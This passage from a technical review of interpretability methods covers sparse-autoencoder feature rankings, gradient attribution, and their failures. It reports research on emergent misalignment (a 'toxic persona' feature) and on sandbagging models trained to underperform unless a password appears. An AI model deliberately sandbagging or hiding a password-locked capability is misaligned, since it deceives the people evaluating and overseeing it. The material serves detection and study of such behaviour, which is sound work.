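2. They steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 and kept those that most strongly produced misaligned answers. They adjusted the steering strength for each feature so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. This left ten features.
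3. They steered the misaligned models in the opposite direction with these ten, which reduced the misalignment.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues called "toxic persona", is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features relate to sarcasm or satire. The researchers suggest that the model learned such characters from its original training data, and that training on bad advice strengthened those characters because they make bad advice more likely.

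They number each feature by its rank in the activation ordering, which shows how much steering changed the selection. The ten final features had ranks 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573, so only one was in the top ten and four were in the top hundred. The nine features with the largest increases may still have had some effect, but it was weaker than that of features much further down the list. The activation ranking was useful because it reduced 2.1 million features to a number that the researchers could test.

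The features had become more active in the fine-tuned models, so suppressing misalignment there is better evidence that the features cause it than producing misalignment in the original model. But the researchers subtracted a fixed amount on every token, whereas ablation would have subtracted each feature's actual contribution.

Activity alone worked well as a warning sign. The increase in the toxic persona feature's activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The increase was already clear when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model trained on that mix scored 0% on the misalignment test. The ranking was also fairly robust to the choice of texts. When the researchers used the fine-tuning data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features were still among the top hundred.

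Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively straightforward. They already knew the behaviour, could reproduce it easily and had a model that could grade it. The fine-tuning was also short and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the most prominent changes.

A ranking by increase also misses features that fine-tuning weakened. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the bottom of the same ranking. The feature whose activation fell most is strongly active at the start of every assistant reply. Steering the misaligned models to restore it brought both the misalignment score and the share of incoherent answers below 1%. Many of the features that best restored good behaviour did little to make the original model misaligned when the researchers steered against them. They seem to protect against misalignment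 without driving it, so a search for features that produce misalignment would probably have missed them.

How often the top candidates fail a causal test depends on how researchers compare the models. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) uses a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on the activations of two models at once. It tested the three features most specific to one model from each of ten pairs, using steering and ablation as well as reading their top examples. Its new method found a causally relevant feature in all ten pairs, while two versions of an existing method, BatchTopK, did so in only four. The paper was evaluating its own method, but the results still show that a plausible difference between two models often fails a causal test.

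### Suggestive labels in sandbagging models

An activation ranking without this kind of follow-up can be hard to interpret, even when the labels look relevant. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests. One team fine-tuned models to sandbag unless the prompt contained a password, and another tried to identify them. After the exercise, the researchers applied an existing SAE for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to Cedar and Oak, two sandbagging models made from that Llama model.

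The first test used 100 ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset. In Cedar, a feature labelled "The assistant is explaining a programming error and its solution" was among the ten most active features on all 100. In Oak, a feature for careful, hedged language was in the top ten on 99, and one labelled "The assistant should reject the user's request" was in the top ten on 60. None of the three was among the original model's ten most frequent features. An investigator might well take these features as signs that a model is withholding something.

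This reading is doubtful because the Alpaca requests were the control set, not the tests on which the models underperformed. A feature that is prominent on every one of them may reflect a general effect of fine-tuning, and is weak evidence about when the model sandbags. Cedar's second most frequent feature, in the top ten on 81 of the requests, was labelled as Indonesian and Malay grammatical particles. That label is not a credible basis for explaining sandbagging, but it comes from the same ranking as the programming-error label and is supported by the same kind of evidence.

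The original model, which had not been trained to sandbag, would also have looked suspicious. Its most active feature on the tests was labelled "The assistant is explaining why it cannot fulfill an unethical request", although the model never explicitly refused. That feature was not among its twenty most active on the ordinary Alpaca requests, so comparing the tests with those requests would have made the feature stand out more.

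Taylor and colleagues also looked for features with relevant labels and found number 17006, "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". It appeared to be more active in Cedar during the tests than in either the original model or Cedar with the password, but only after they shifted Cedar's activations so that its median on the Alpaca requests matched the original model's. On those requests, Cedar's activation was 1.01 units lower. Even if the feature were equally active in both models during the tests, adding 1.01 to Cedar's values would make it look more active in Cedar.

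Feature 17006 also corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar sandbagged on each test. In Oak, it did not differ significantly between the sandbagging and unlocked versions. The researchers did not steer or ablate any of these features, but listed both experiments as future work. They still disagreed about whether SAEs would have helped during the exercise.

### Reasoning features and the words that go with them

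A similar dispute concerns models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, wanted to find the features responsible for this reasoning. They started from ten words that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, uses much more often than ordinary written solutions do. These are words of the kind that express doubt or a change of approach, such as "perhaps" or "alternatively". Their ReasonScore favours features that are active near these words:

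$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{\,0.7} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

$\mu_i^{R}$ is the mean activation of feature $i$ in a window from two tokens before a reasoning word to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its mean activation everywhere else. Dividing by the sums gives each feature's share of all activation. $H_i$ measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 if it is active around only one to 1 if it is equally active around all ten.

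A detector for a single word scores badly, because $H_i = 0$ removes the whole first term. A feature that is equally active around two of the ten words has $H_i = 0.30$ and keeps 43% of the term. But a feature that only detects the ten words, and is equally active around each, has $H_i = 1$ and keeps the whole term. The score therefore can't distinguish a feature for reasoning from one that only detects words associated with it.

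Galichin and colleagues used further evidence to make this distinction. They applied the score to an SAE with 65,536 features on an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, took the top 200, and kept 46 that they judged to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with each of the 46 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose by at least 0.5 points for nine features, changed little or fell by at most 2 points for 29, and fell by up to 4 points for the other eight. They tested the best features further, and some made the model's reasoning longer and more accurate. The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, amounts to only four of the competition's 30 problems. The gains on MATH-500 are partly a result of selection, since the researchers had chosen the features by their performance on it.

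Their other argument is that the features appear only in reasoning models. None of the 46 had a close match in an SAE for the base model. After they fine-tuned that SAE on the reasoning model and reasoning texts, 51 to 60% of the features had one. But a missing match is weak evidence that a feature is new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction of an existing feature, and that current methods can't distinguish this from a new feature. It also notes that finding a feature only in the fine-tuned model doesn't show that the model uses it.

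The most thorough criticism comes from Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. They studied the same SAE, among others, but did not test the 46 features. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning texts from ordinary web text. They measured separation with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, so that features with different activation scales could be compared.

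They then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary text. This significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. That range includes small effects and uses the results from the most successful of several ways to insert the tokens. In the 14 combinations reported in most detail, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect. Since the text contained no reasoning, these features respond at least partly to words.

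For 248 features that passed this test, a language model had up to ten rounds to write counterexamples: text without reasoning that activated the feature, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. Ma and colleagues classified none of the 248 as a genuine reasoning feature. The paraphrases are less convincing evidence, because Tian and colleagues and Huang and colleagues found that ordinary features also miss texts that fit them. Missing some paraphrases therefore does not show that a feature tracks only words. The text without reasoning is more informative, because many features responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", whether or not any reasoning followed.

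Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might prefer such cues. Suppose that the activation during reasoning has two parts of equal size. One is a fixed cue, always in the same direction, and the other varies from text to text across 100 directions:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g, \qquad a = b = 1$$

The sparsity penalty in effect subtracts a constant from the size of every component and sets any component smaller than that constant to zero. If the constant is 0.2, the cue shrinks from size 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared size. The other part has a typical size of only 0.1 in each of its 100 directions, so most of it disappears. By the paper's formula, it keeps at most 5.4% of its squared size on average. This idealised model leaves out how SAEs train, but it suggests that the features easiest to find may be those that track a recurring phrase.

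The features may still influence the model's output. Ma and colleagues report that steering in their own small test produced minimal changes or reductions in accuracy, but some of the reductions were large. Steering with one feature lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9% to 13.6%. This shows that the direction affects the output, though a strong push in many directions might damage a model's answers. A feature for the word "wait" could also lengthen an answer by making the model write "wait" more often. Researchers could separate this from an effect on reasoning by comparing steering with inserting such words directly, which Ma and colleagues note can also raise scores on these benchmarks.

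## Ranking features by gradients: what attribution estimates and where it fails

Attribution estimates, for every feature at once, how much the behaviour's score $m$ would fall if that feature were removed. Unlike scores based on activity, it takes the model's output into account.

### From ablation to attribution

Zero-ablating feature $i$ replaces the activation $x$ with $x - f_i d_i$, and $m$ falls by

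$$m(x) - m(x - f_i\,d_i)$$

Measuring this takes a separate run of the model for each active feature at each token. With 300 active features per token, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would need 300,000 runs. Neurons would need even more, because most of them are never exactly zero. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

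A first-order Taylor expansion avoids most of these runs. It treats $m$ as a straight line near $x$, so that for a change $\delta$ in the activation

$$m(x + \delta) \approx m(x) + \nabla m(x)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient $\nabla m(x)$ lists how fast $m$ rises with each component of $x$. Putting in $\delta = -f_i d_i$ gives

$$m(x) - m(x - f_i\,d_i) \;\approx\; f_i\,\big(\nabla m(x)\cdot d_i\big)$$

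The right-hand side is the feature's attribution, which is its activation times the gradient along its direction. One forward pass gives the activations, and one backward pass, as in training, gives the gradient at every token. After that, each additional feature requires only a multiplication.

Other interventions need a different term in place of $f_i$. For mean-ablation, the term is $f_i - \bar{f}_i$. For a pair of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", it is the difference between the feature's activations on the two prompts. Researchers call this last version attribution patching because it approximates activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another.

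### The gradient with and without the activation

In the invented example, ranking by gradient alone puts E first, at 2.0, ahead of C at 0.5. This makes E a good candidate for steering, but it was inactive on this token, so it contributed nothing.

Multiplying each feature's gradient by its activation gives the estimates shown earlier beside the TF-IDF scores: 1.5 for C, 0.24 for B, 0.20 for A, and zero for D and E. A feature now needs both a nonzero activation and a nonzero gradient to rank highly, so D, which ranked first by TF-IDF, ties with E for last.

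In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) also recommend using the gradient to find features that could best push a model towards a given answer, and attribution to estimate which features did produce it. The attribution estimate still depends on a baseline and on the straight-line approximation, and both can fail badly.

### Comparing two answers to the same prompt

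Dupre la Tour and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, wanted to replace the activation ranking with which Wang and colleagues had begun their search for the causes of emergent misalignment, partly because it requires two closely related models. Their alternative uses a single model and prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly:

1. Sample two answers to the same prompt, $C$ with the unwanted behaviour and $C'$ without it.
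2. Compute the log-loss $L$ of $C$, which is minus its log-probability, and the gradient $g_t$ of $L$ with respect to the middle-layer activation $x_t$ at each token $t$ of the prompt.
3. For each feature, take the projection $x_t \cdot d_i$, which measures how far the activation points in the feature's direction, and subtract the average projection $\bar{x}\cdot d_i$ over a large set of prompts.
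4. Multiply the two:

$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x})\cdot d_i\big)$$

5. Average over the prompt's tokens, subtract the same quantity for $C'$, and average over many pairs.

The minus sign is there because the loss falls when the answer becomes more likely. The prompt comes before either answer, so $x_t$ is identical for both and only the gradients differ. The difference therefore measures how strongly each direction already present in the prompt favoured $C$ over $C'$. Suppose a feature for medical questions has an attribution of 0.8 for the bad answer and 0.7 for the good one, a difference of only 0.1. A feature with 0.3 for the bad answer and −0.2 for the good one has a difference of 0.5 and ranks above it. Because the average covers only the prompt, this calculation misses any feature that becomes active only after the first few words of the bad answer.

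The method also skips the SAE's encoder, since it uses the projection $x_t\cdot d_i$ where ablation would use the activation $f_i$. A feature can therefore get a high attribution even when $f_i = 0$ and zero-ablating it would change nothing. Suppose feature $i$ is inactive, but another feature is active at strength 5 and its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with $d_i$, both directions having length 1. The other feature alone gives a projection of $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ on $d_i$. If the average projection is zero and the log-probability rises by 0.5 per unit along $d_i$, feature $i$ gets an attribution of $2 \times 0.5 = 1.0$.

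Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction can also be useful, because it can detect information that the feature misses. In Chanin and colleagues' SAE, the "starts with S" feature did not activate on the word "short" because a more specific feature had absorbed that information. A projection onto the "starts with S" direction could still detect it. But the score is for a direction in the activation, so an investigator should also check $f_i$ before writing that the feature was active and contributed.

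Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried the method on two models. OpenAI had fine-tuned the first on inaccurate health information, which made it misaligned more generally. The second sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. They used 35 pairs of answers sampled from the first model and 148 pairs for the second. In each case, they took the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. For comparison, they also took the 100 with the largest activation difference between the misaligned model and a separate aligned one. They then steered the misaligned model against each feature and the aligned model towards it, and GPT-5 graded the answers.

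In both cases, more attribution features than activation features could reduce or induce the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. The same feature topped both attribution rankings. It also induced each behaviour more strongly than any other feature on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The researchers call it "provocative", although its description varies with the labelling method.

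These results support using attribution to choose candidate features. They are weaker evidence about why the model gave the original bad answers, because the researchers tested the features by steering and did not report ablating them on the original prompts. The attribution score was also built from examples of the behaviour, while the score it was compared with was built from everything that differs between two models, so the gradient may not account for all of the advantage. Guo and colleagues tested gradient-based predictions more directly and found that they matched the sign of the measured effect of ablating single features far more often than predictions from trained classifiers did.

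### Saturation and redundancy

Attribution extrapolates from the gradient at the model's actual activation. If $m$ has levelled off there, the gradient is close to zero even when the feature is what brought $m$ to that level. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, shows how large the error can be. It rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat above 5. For a feature with activation 6 and a baseline of 0:

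- The gradient at 6 is about 0.0025, so attribution gives $6 \times 0.0025 \approx 0.015$.
- The true change is $\sigma(6) - \sigma(0) = 0.998 - 0.5 \approx 0.50$.

Attribution underestimates the effect by a factor of more than thirty. The gradient at the baseline is 0.25, so using that instead would give $6 \times 0.25 = 1.5$, about three times the true effect. Dupre la Tour and Mossing acknowledge that their approximation is poor on the plateau of a sigmoid.

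This can happen in many parts of a transformer. An attention head, for example, turns scores into weights with a softmax, a function that levels off once one token has nearly all the weight. Small changes to the scores then barely change the weights, but removing whatever produced the scores may shift the head's attention to different tokens entirely. Kramár and colleagues patched individual components of Pythia-12B and compared the true effects with attribution's estimates. Many of the components that attribution ranked much too low were inputs to the softmax, and replacing them changed the attention weights considerably.

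However, the error can also arise further downstream from the component. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and almost uncorrelated with it. In one of the paper's tasks, a model has to complete "John gave a book to" with "Mary". One attention head in GPT-2 ranked seventh by its true effect but 27th by attribution, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The error also varies with the task. For the five most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 20% of the range of true effects on the task with names and 53% on factual recall.

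Redundancy is harder to deal with, because ablation misses it too. Suppose that either of two features is enough to make a model refuse a request:

$$m = \min(1,\; a + b), \qquad a = b = 1$$

Removing either $a$ or $b$ alone leaves $m$ at $\min(1, 1) = 1$, while removing both takes it from 1 to 0. The function is flat at $a + b = 2$, so both attributions are also zero. Attribution therefore predicts the effect of each single ablation exactly, but an investigator who relies on either attribution or single ablations would miss both causes. To find them she has to remove features together, and 300 active features make 44,850 pairs, not counting larger groups.

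Removing a component can also cause later ones to change their behaviour and restore part of the output. Kramár and colleagues point out that the total effect of patching can therefore be much smaller than the component's direct contribution to the output. They judged attribution against that total effect, so a good score in their tests doesn't rule out missing such a component.

### The choice of target, baseline and text

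The target $m$ can also be saturated. When $m$ is the log-probability of a token, its gradient with respect to that token's logit is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. If $p = 0.99$ and a feature adds 2 to the token's logit and does nothing else, attribution estimates the feature's effect as $2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$. Removing the feature would actually reduce the probability to 0.93 and the log-probability by 0.06. If $m$ were the token's logit minus that of an alternative, the estimate and the true change would both be exactly 2. Kramár and colleagues note that logit differences are easier to approximate because they are linear in the logits, but that the result depends on the chosen alternative, which may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible.

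The factor $1 - p$ also matters when the text did not come from the model. If an investigator pastes in an answer written by a person or another model, words that the model would almost never have chosen, say with $p = 0.001$, get a factor of 0.999, while words it would have written anyway get a factor near 0. The ranking then mostly shows which features made those few unlikely words more or less likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing advise computing attribution on answers sampled from the model under study, because it only makes sense to ask what led the model to write an answer if the model wrote it.

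The baseline can change the ranking too. If feature A, whose activation is 40, has an average activation of 20, its attribution is 0.20 against zero and $(40 - 20) \times 0.005 = 0.10$ against the average. A feature that is equally active on every token scores zero against its average. An inactive feature can have a nonzero score against its average. If E's average is 0.01, it gets $(0 - 0.01)\times 2.0 = -0.02$, meaning that its absence slightly reduced the behaviour's log-probability. An investigator can use a zero baseline to estimate a feature's whole contribution, or an average baseline to find what was unusual about this prompt.

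Averaging over prompts can cancel positive and negative effects. A feature that raises $m$ by 1.0 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 1.0 on the rest averages zero. Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging, which gives this feature a score of 1.0. But noise no longer cancels either. A feature whose estimates alternate between +0.3 and −0.3 because of noise scores 0.3 and ranks above one with a steady effect of 0.2.

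Cancellation can also happen within a single prompt. A feature affects the output directly through the residual stream and indirectly through later layers that respond to it. Suppose the direct effect is +1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of +0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is +0.01, which is ten times too small.

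### Better approximations and their cost

*Integrated gradients* replaces the gradient at the actual activation with an average of gradients at points between the baseline and that activation. Marks and colleagues use ten equally spaced points, starting at the baseline. In the sigmoid example, these are 0, 0.6, 1.2 and so on up to 5.4. The average gradient is 0.095, which gives an estimate of $6 \times 0.095 \approx 0.57$. This is much closer to the true 0.50 than the earlier estimate of 0.015, and more points would bring it closer still.

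Whether integrated gradients helps with redundancy depends on which features change along the path. If $a$ goes from 0 to 1 while $b$ stays at 1, then $\min(1, a+b)$ is flat and $a$ still gets zero. If both rise from 0 to 1 together, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each feature gets 0.5. This divides the credit more sensibly but no longer predicts the effect of removing one feature, which is zero.

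This method requires ten backward passes instead of one. Marks and colleagues can process features in parallel when they do not depend on each other, but features in successive layers need separate passes, so the computation also grows with depth. Zhang and Wang, who computed it for each attention head separately, estimate that it takes about 25 GPU-days per task for a model with 8 billion parameters.

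Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion:

$$m(x + \delta) - m(x) \approx \nabla m\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. The second term needs only one more backward pass, because the method computes the product $H\delta$ without building $H$. Zhang and Wang divide the size of this term by the size of the first to get a warning score, and suggest distrusting estimates whose score exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had estimates that far off.

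In the sigmoid example, the warning is more useful than the correction. At $a = 6$ the second term is about three times the first, so the score is ten times the threshold. Adding the term raises the estimate only from 0.015 to 0.059, still far from the true value of 0.50, because the curvature at 6 hardly reflects the steep part of the function near 0. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the path into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, the error on the names task fell from 18% to 3% in GPT-2 and from 20% to 4% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the error on factual recall in Llama fell only from 53% to 49%. In Pythia-410M, a single-step correction doubled the error on the names task. They leave scaling the method to SAE features for future work.

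AtP\*, an earlier set of repairs by Kramár and colleagues, targets two faults. For saturated attention, it recalculates the softmax exactly and uses gradients only for the layers after it, which takes less compute than two forward runs. For cancellation between direct and indirect effects, it runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In the example above, blocking the layer responsible for the −0.99 would reveal the +1.0. Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on neurons and parts of attention heads, not on SAE features.

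*Relevance propagation* changes the backward pass. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) adapted it from older methods for explaining image classifiers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as taking the gradient through a replacement model that computes the same outputs but passes gradients back by different rules. Most of these rules treat part of a nonlinear step as a constant. For example, the activation function SiLU is $a \cdot \sigma(a)$. At $a = -1.28$ it reaches its minimum, −0.28, where its gradient is zero, so ordinary attribution is also zero. Holding $\sigma(a)$ constant at 0.22 gives an attribution of $-1.28 \times 0.22 = -0.28$, which equals the change in SiLU's output from a baseline of zero.

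Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with real patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the names task. The table gives some of the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement.

| Model and component | Attribution | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, attention outputs | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Large, MLP outputs | 0.006 | 0.956 |
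| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B, residual stream | 0.230 | 0.549 |

The residual stream matters most here because many SAEs, including the one Templeton and colleagues used, are trained on it. Relevance propagation is clearly better there than ordinary attribution and takes no more compute, but with a correlation of only 0.549 in one of the two largest models, it could still rank features wrongly. Its rules also have to suit the model's architecture. The experiments covered single-token answers with a known contrasting prompt, which an investigator studying a long free-form answer may not have.

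With any of these approximations, an investigator can ablate the top-ranked features and discard those with no real effect. Kramár and colleagues build this check into their procedure, so they worry less about false positives than about components that attribution ranks too low to be checked. To limit that risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be. SAEs make exhaustive checking more realistic because zero-ablating an inactive feature does nothing, so an investigator studying one important token only has to ablate each of the few hundred active features.

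### Sparse feature circuits

A ranked list leaves out how the features work together. The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues use attribution to add this. They place an SAE at the output of every attention block and MLP and in the residual stream after each layer, and treat every feature and every error term as a node in a graph. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompts and record all nodes and the target $m$.
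2. Run it backwards to get the gradient of $m$ at every node.
3. Estimate each node's effect, average it over the prompts, and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in absolute size.
4. Use a similar approximation to estimate how much each kept node affects $m$ through each later one, and keep the connections above a second threshold.

Ordinary attribution was accurate for most nodes, but it underestimated the effects of those in the first MLP and the early residual stream. These nodes have the most layers after them, which fits Zhang and Wang's finding that the error comes from the downstream network. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, with ten steps. Jafari and colleagues later used relevance propagation to build circuits of about the same quality for the same model, Pythia-70M, without those steps.

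To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average and calculated its faithfulness:

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average, so a score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's performance. On the task of choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are", 100 nodes explained most of the performance of Pythia-70M, and 500 explained most of that of Gemma-2-2B. Explaining half took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B. This comparison overstates the advantage of features, because the feature circuits include error terms, each of which is a whole vector that nobody can interpret. The test also left out the first third of each circuit, because the early nodes mostly respond to particular words that did not recur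 in the test prompts.

The circuit that people could read was much less complete. For sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia-70M, few enough to label by hand. The mechanism they describe is plausible. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect where the relative clause ends and help carry the subject's number there, and a last group promotes the matching verb form. But the circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it recovered only about a fifth of what the averaged-out model had lost, so most of the behaviour depended on nodes outside the circuit.

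Attribution estimates of the connections between features can also fail if the SAEs keep only the top $k$ features. A small change in one layer can push a feature in the next over the cutoff, and its activation then jumps from zero. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* tested this on five pairs of public TopK SAEs. Zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE kept in 74 to 89% of cases. An ordinary attribution graph predicts no change for features that newly enter the top $k$. On one Pythia-70M pair, its median error was 0.739 times the size of the true change. Adding the predicted changes and then selecting the top $k$ again reduced the error to 0.121. For ReLU SAEs, which don't limit the number of active features, the ordinary graph's error was 0.075. The Pythia circuits of Marks and colleagues used ReLU SAEs, so this fault should affect them little.

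More accurate feature predictions did not give better predictions of the model's behaviour. In the paper's test, which inserted the predicted activations and measured the preference for the correct verb form, the average error was 0.285 logits for the version that predicted features more accurately and 0.146 for the ordinary one. Predicting no change would have given an error of 0.237. The features that enter and leave the SAE's selection describe a larger change than the activation undergoes, and a change in the error term cancels the excess. Some connections in such a graph may therefore reflect the SAE's selection rule more than the model's computation.

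Marks and colleagues' most convincing evidence came from actually ablating features in the profession classifier that relied on gender. They had trained it only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, then tested it on an equal mix of men and women in both professions. The human judge marked 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit as irrelevant. Removing these raised accuracy on profession from 61.9% to 88.5% and cut the rate at which the classifier's answers matched gender from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Removing 55 random features had almost no effect. In Gemma-2-2B, removing 43 of 46 features reduced the reliance on gender just as well, but accuracy on profession rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. It reached 95.0% after the researchers retrained the final classification layer on the original one-sided biographies with those features still removed.

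## Whether the rankings predict what interventions do

Three papers from September and October 2026 compared feature rankings with the measured effects of ablation and steering, and their results seem to conflict. Guo and colleagues could usually predict from gradients whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the probability of the model's answer. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found that attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with measured effects. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found that ablating the features with the largest gradients changed few of the model's answers. Much of the conflict is explained by differences in what each team took the gradient of and whether they multiplied it by the feature's activation.

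### What activity and outputs leave open

Guo and colleagues prove that the activations and outputs on a set of prompts generally cannot determine what an intervention will do. Suppose an investigator has two prompts. On the first, the activation vector is $(0, 0)$ and $m = 0$. On the second, it is $(1, 0)$ and $m = 1$. Three different functions fit these data exactly, because $x_2$ is zero on both prompts:

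$$m = x_1, \qquad m = x_1 + 5x_2, \qquad m = x_1 - 5x_2$$

Steering at strength 1 with a feature whose direction is $(0, 1)$ changes $m$ by 0, 5 or −5, depending on which function the model computes. Any statistic from the two prompts, such as a correlation or a TF-IDF score, is the same in all three cases.

In the general version, let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between the observed activations, and let $\bar{u}$ be the average change that the intervention makes to the activation. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and define

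$$m_\zeta(x) = m(x) + \zeta\cdot(x - x^{(1)})$$

where $x^{(1)}$ is the activation on one of the prompts. The added term is zero on every observed prompt, so $m$ and $m_\zeta$ produce identical data. But their predictions for the intervention differ by $\zeta\cdot\bar{u}$. If $\bar{u}$ lies even partly outside $V$, a suitable $\zeta$ makes this difference any number at all, and the data determine neither the size nor the sign of the effect.

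This situation is common. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group had more than eleven prompts, so $V$ had at most ten dimensions, while GPT-2's activation at a single token has 768. In the median case, more than 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside $V$. More prompts would cover more directions. The proof also lets $m$ be almost any smooth function, but an investigator usually has one particular model and can compute its gradient. The result therefore supports using gradients and does not limit what she can learn with access to the model.

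### Three ways a probe's prediction can differ from attribution

A *linear probe* is a regression or classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. For each feature, Guo and colleagues fitted $m$ to how far the last token's activation points in the feature's direction. Multiplying the fitted slope by the change that an intervention makes there gives a predicted change in $m$, written $\rho$. They compared it with the attribution $\alpha$, which in their definition is the gradient times the change in the activation, averaged over prompts. The difference splits exactly into three terms:

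$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The term $s$ appears when $m$ is curved. Suppose the activation $x$ is −1 or 1 equally often, and $m = x^3$. A straight line through the two observed points has slope 1, but the gradient at both points is 3. For a push of size 1, the probe predicts a change of 1 and attribution predicts 3, so $s = -2$.

The term $c$ appears when something else varies with what the probe measures. Suppose the activation has two components that are always equal, and $m$ depends only on the second. A probe on the first component learns a slope of 1, but pushing that component alone has no effect on $m$, so $c = 1$. The second component could be the same feature at an earlier token, or another of several features that share a concept.

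The term $e$ appears when the size of the edit and the gradient vary together from prompt to prompt. This cannot happen in steering with a fixed strength, but it can in ablation, which removes more on some prompts than on others. Suppose a feature's activation $x$ is 0 or 2 equally often, and $m = x^2/4$. The fitted slope is 0.5 and ablation removes 1 on average, so the probe predicts −0.5. The gradient is 0 when the activation is 0, and 1 when the activation is 2. Ablation removes 2 in the second case, so the average attribution is −1 and $e = -0.5$.

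In the last example, the probe is correct. Ablation lowers $m$ from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the average effect is −0.5. Attribution estimates twice that. The formula measures only how far the probe is from the attribution, so Guo and colleagues still had to run the interventions to measure the true effect.

Even without a probe, it is safer to multiply the activation by the gradient on each prompt and then average the products than to average the activations and gradients separately and multiply the averages. In the example, the second method gives $1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$ for the size of the attribution, when the average of the products is 1. In the experiments, the part of the attribution that the second method leaves out was larger than the part it keeps for 17 to 52% of the ablated features, depending on the model.

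### Predictions and measured effects in four models

Guo and colleagues used GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with one public SAE on the residual stream. Their eleven tasks included country capitals, antonyms and addition. For $m$, they used the log-probability of the correct answer. They chose candidate features with FDFI, which ranks features by how much their activity helps predict the output, accounting for correlations between features.

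In one case, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Of the 39 features FDFI selected for this task, ablating the one it ranked first raised the probability only to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Ablating the top feature changed the activation four times as much, so a small edit does not explain its small effect. In standard deviations of the log-probability, the changes predicted from the gradient were 0.012 and 0.224, close to the measured 0.015 and 0.201. The case illustrates the problem but is poor evidence of how often it occurs, because the researchers chose it afterwards by a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI.

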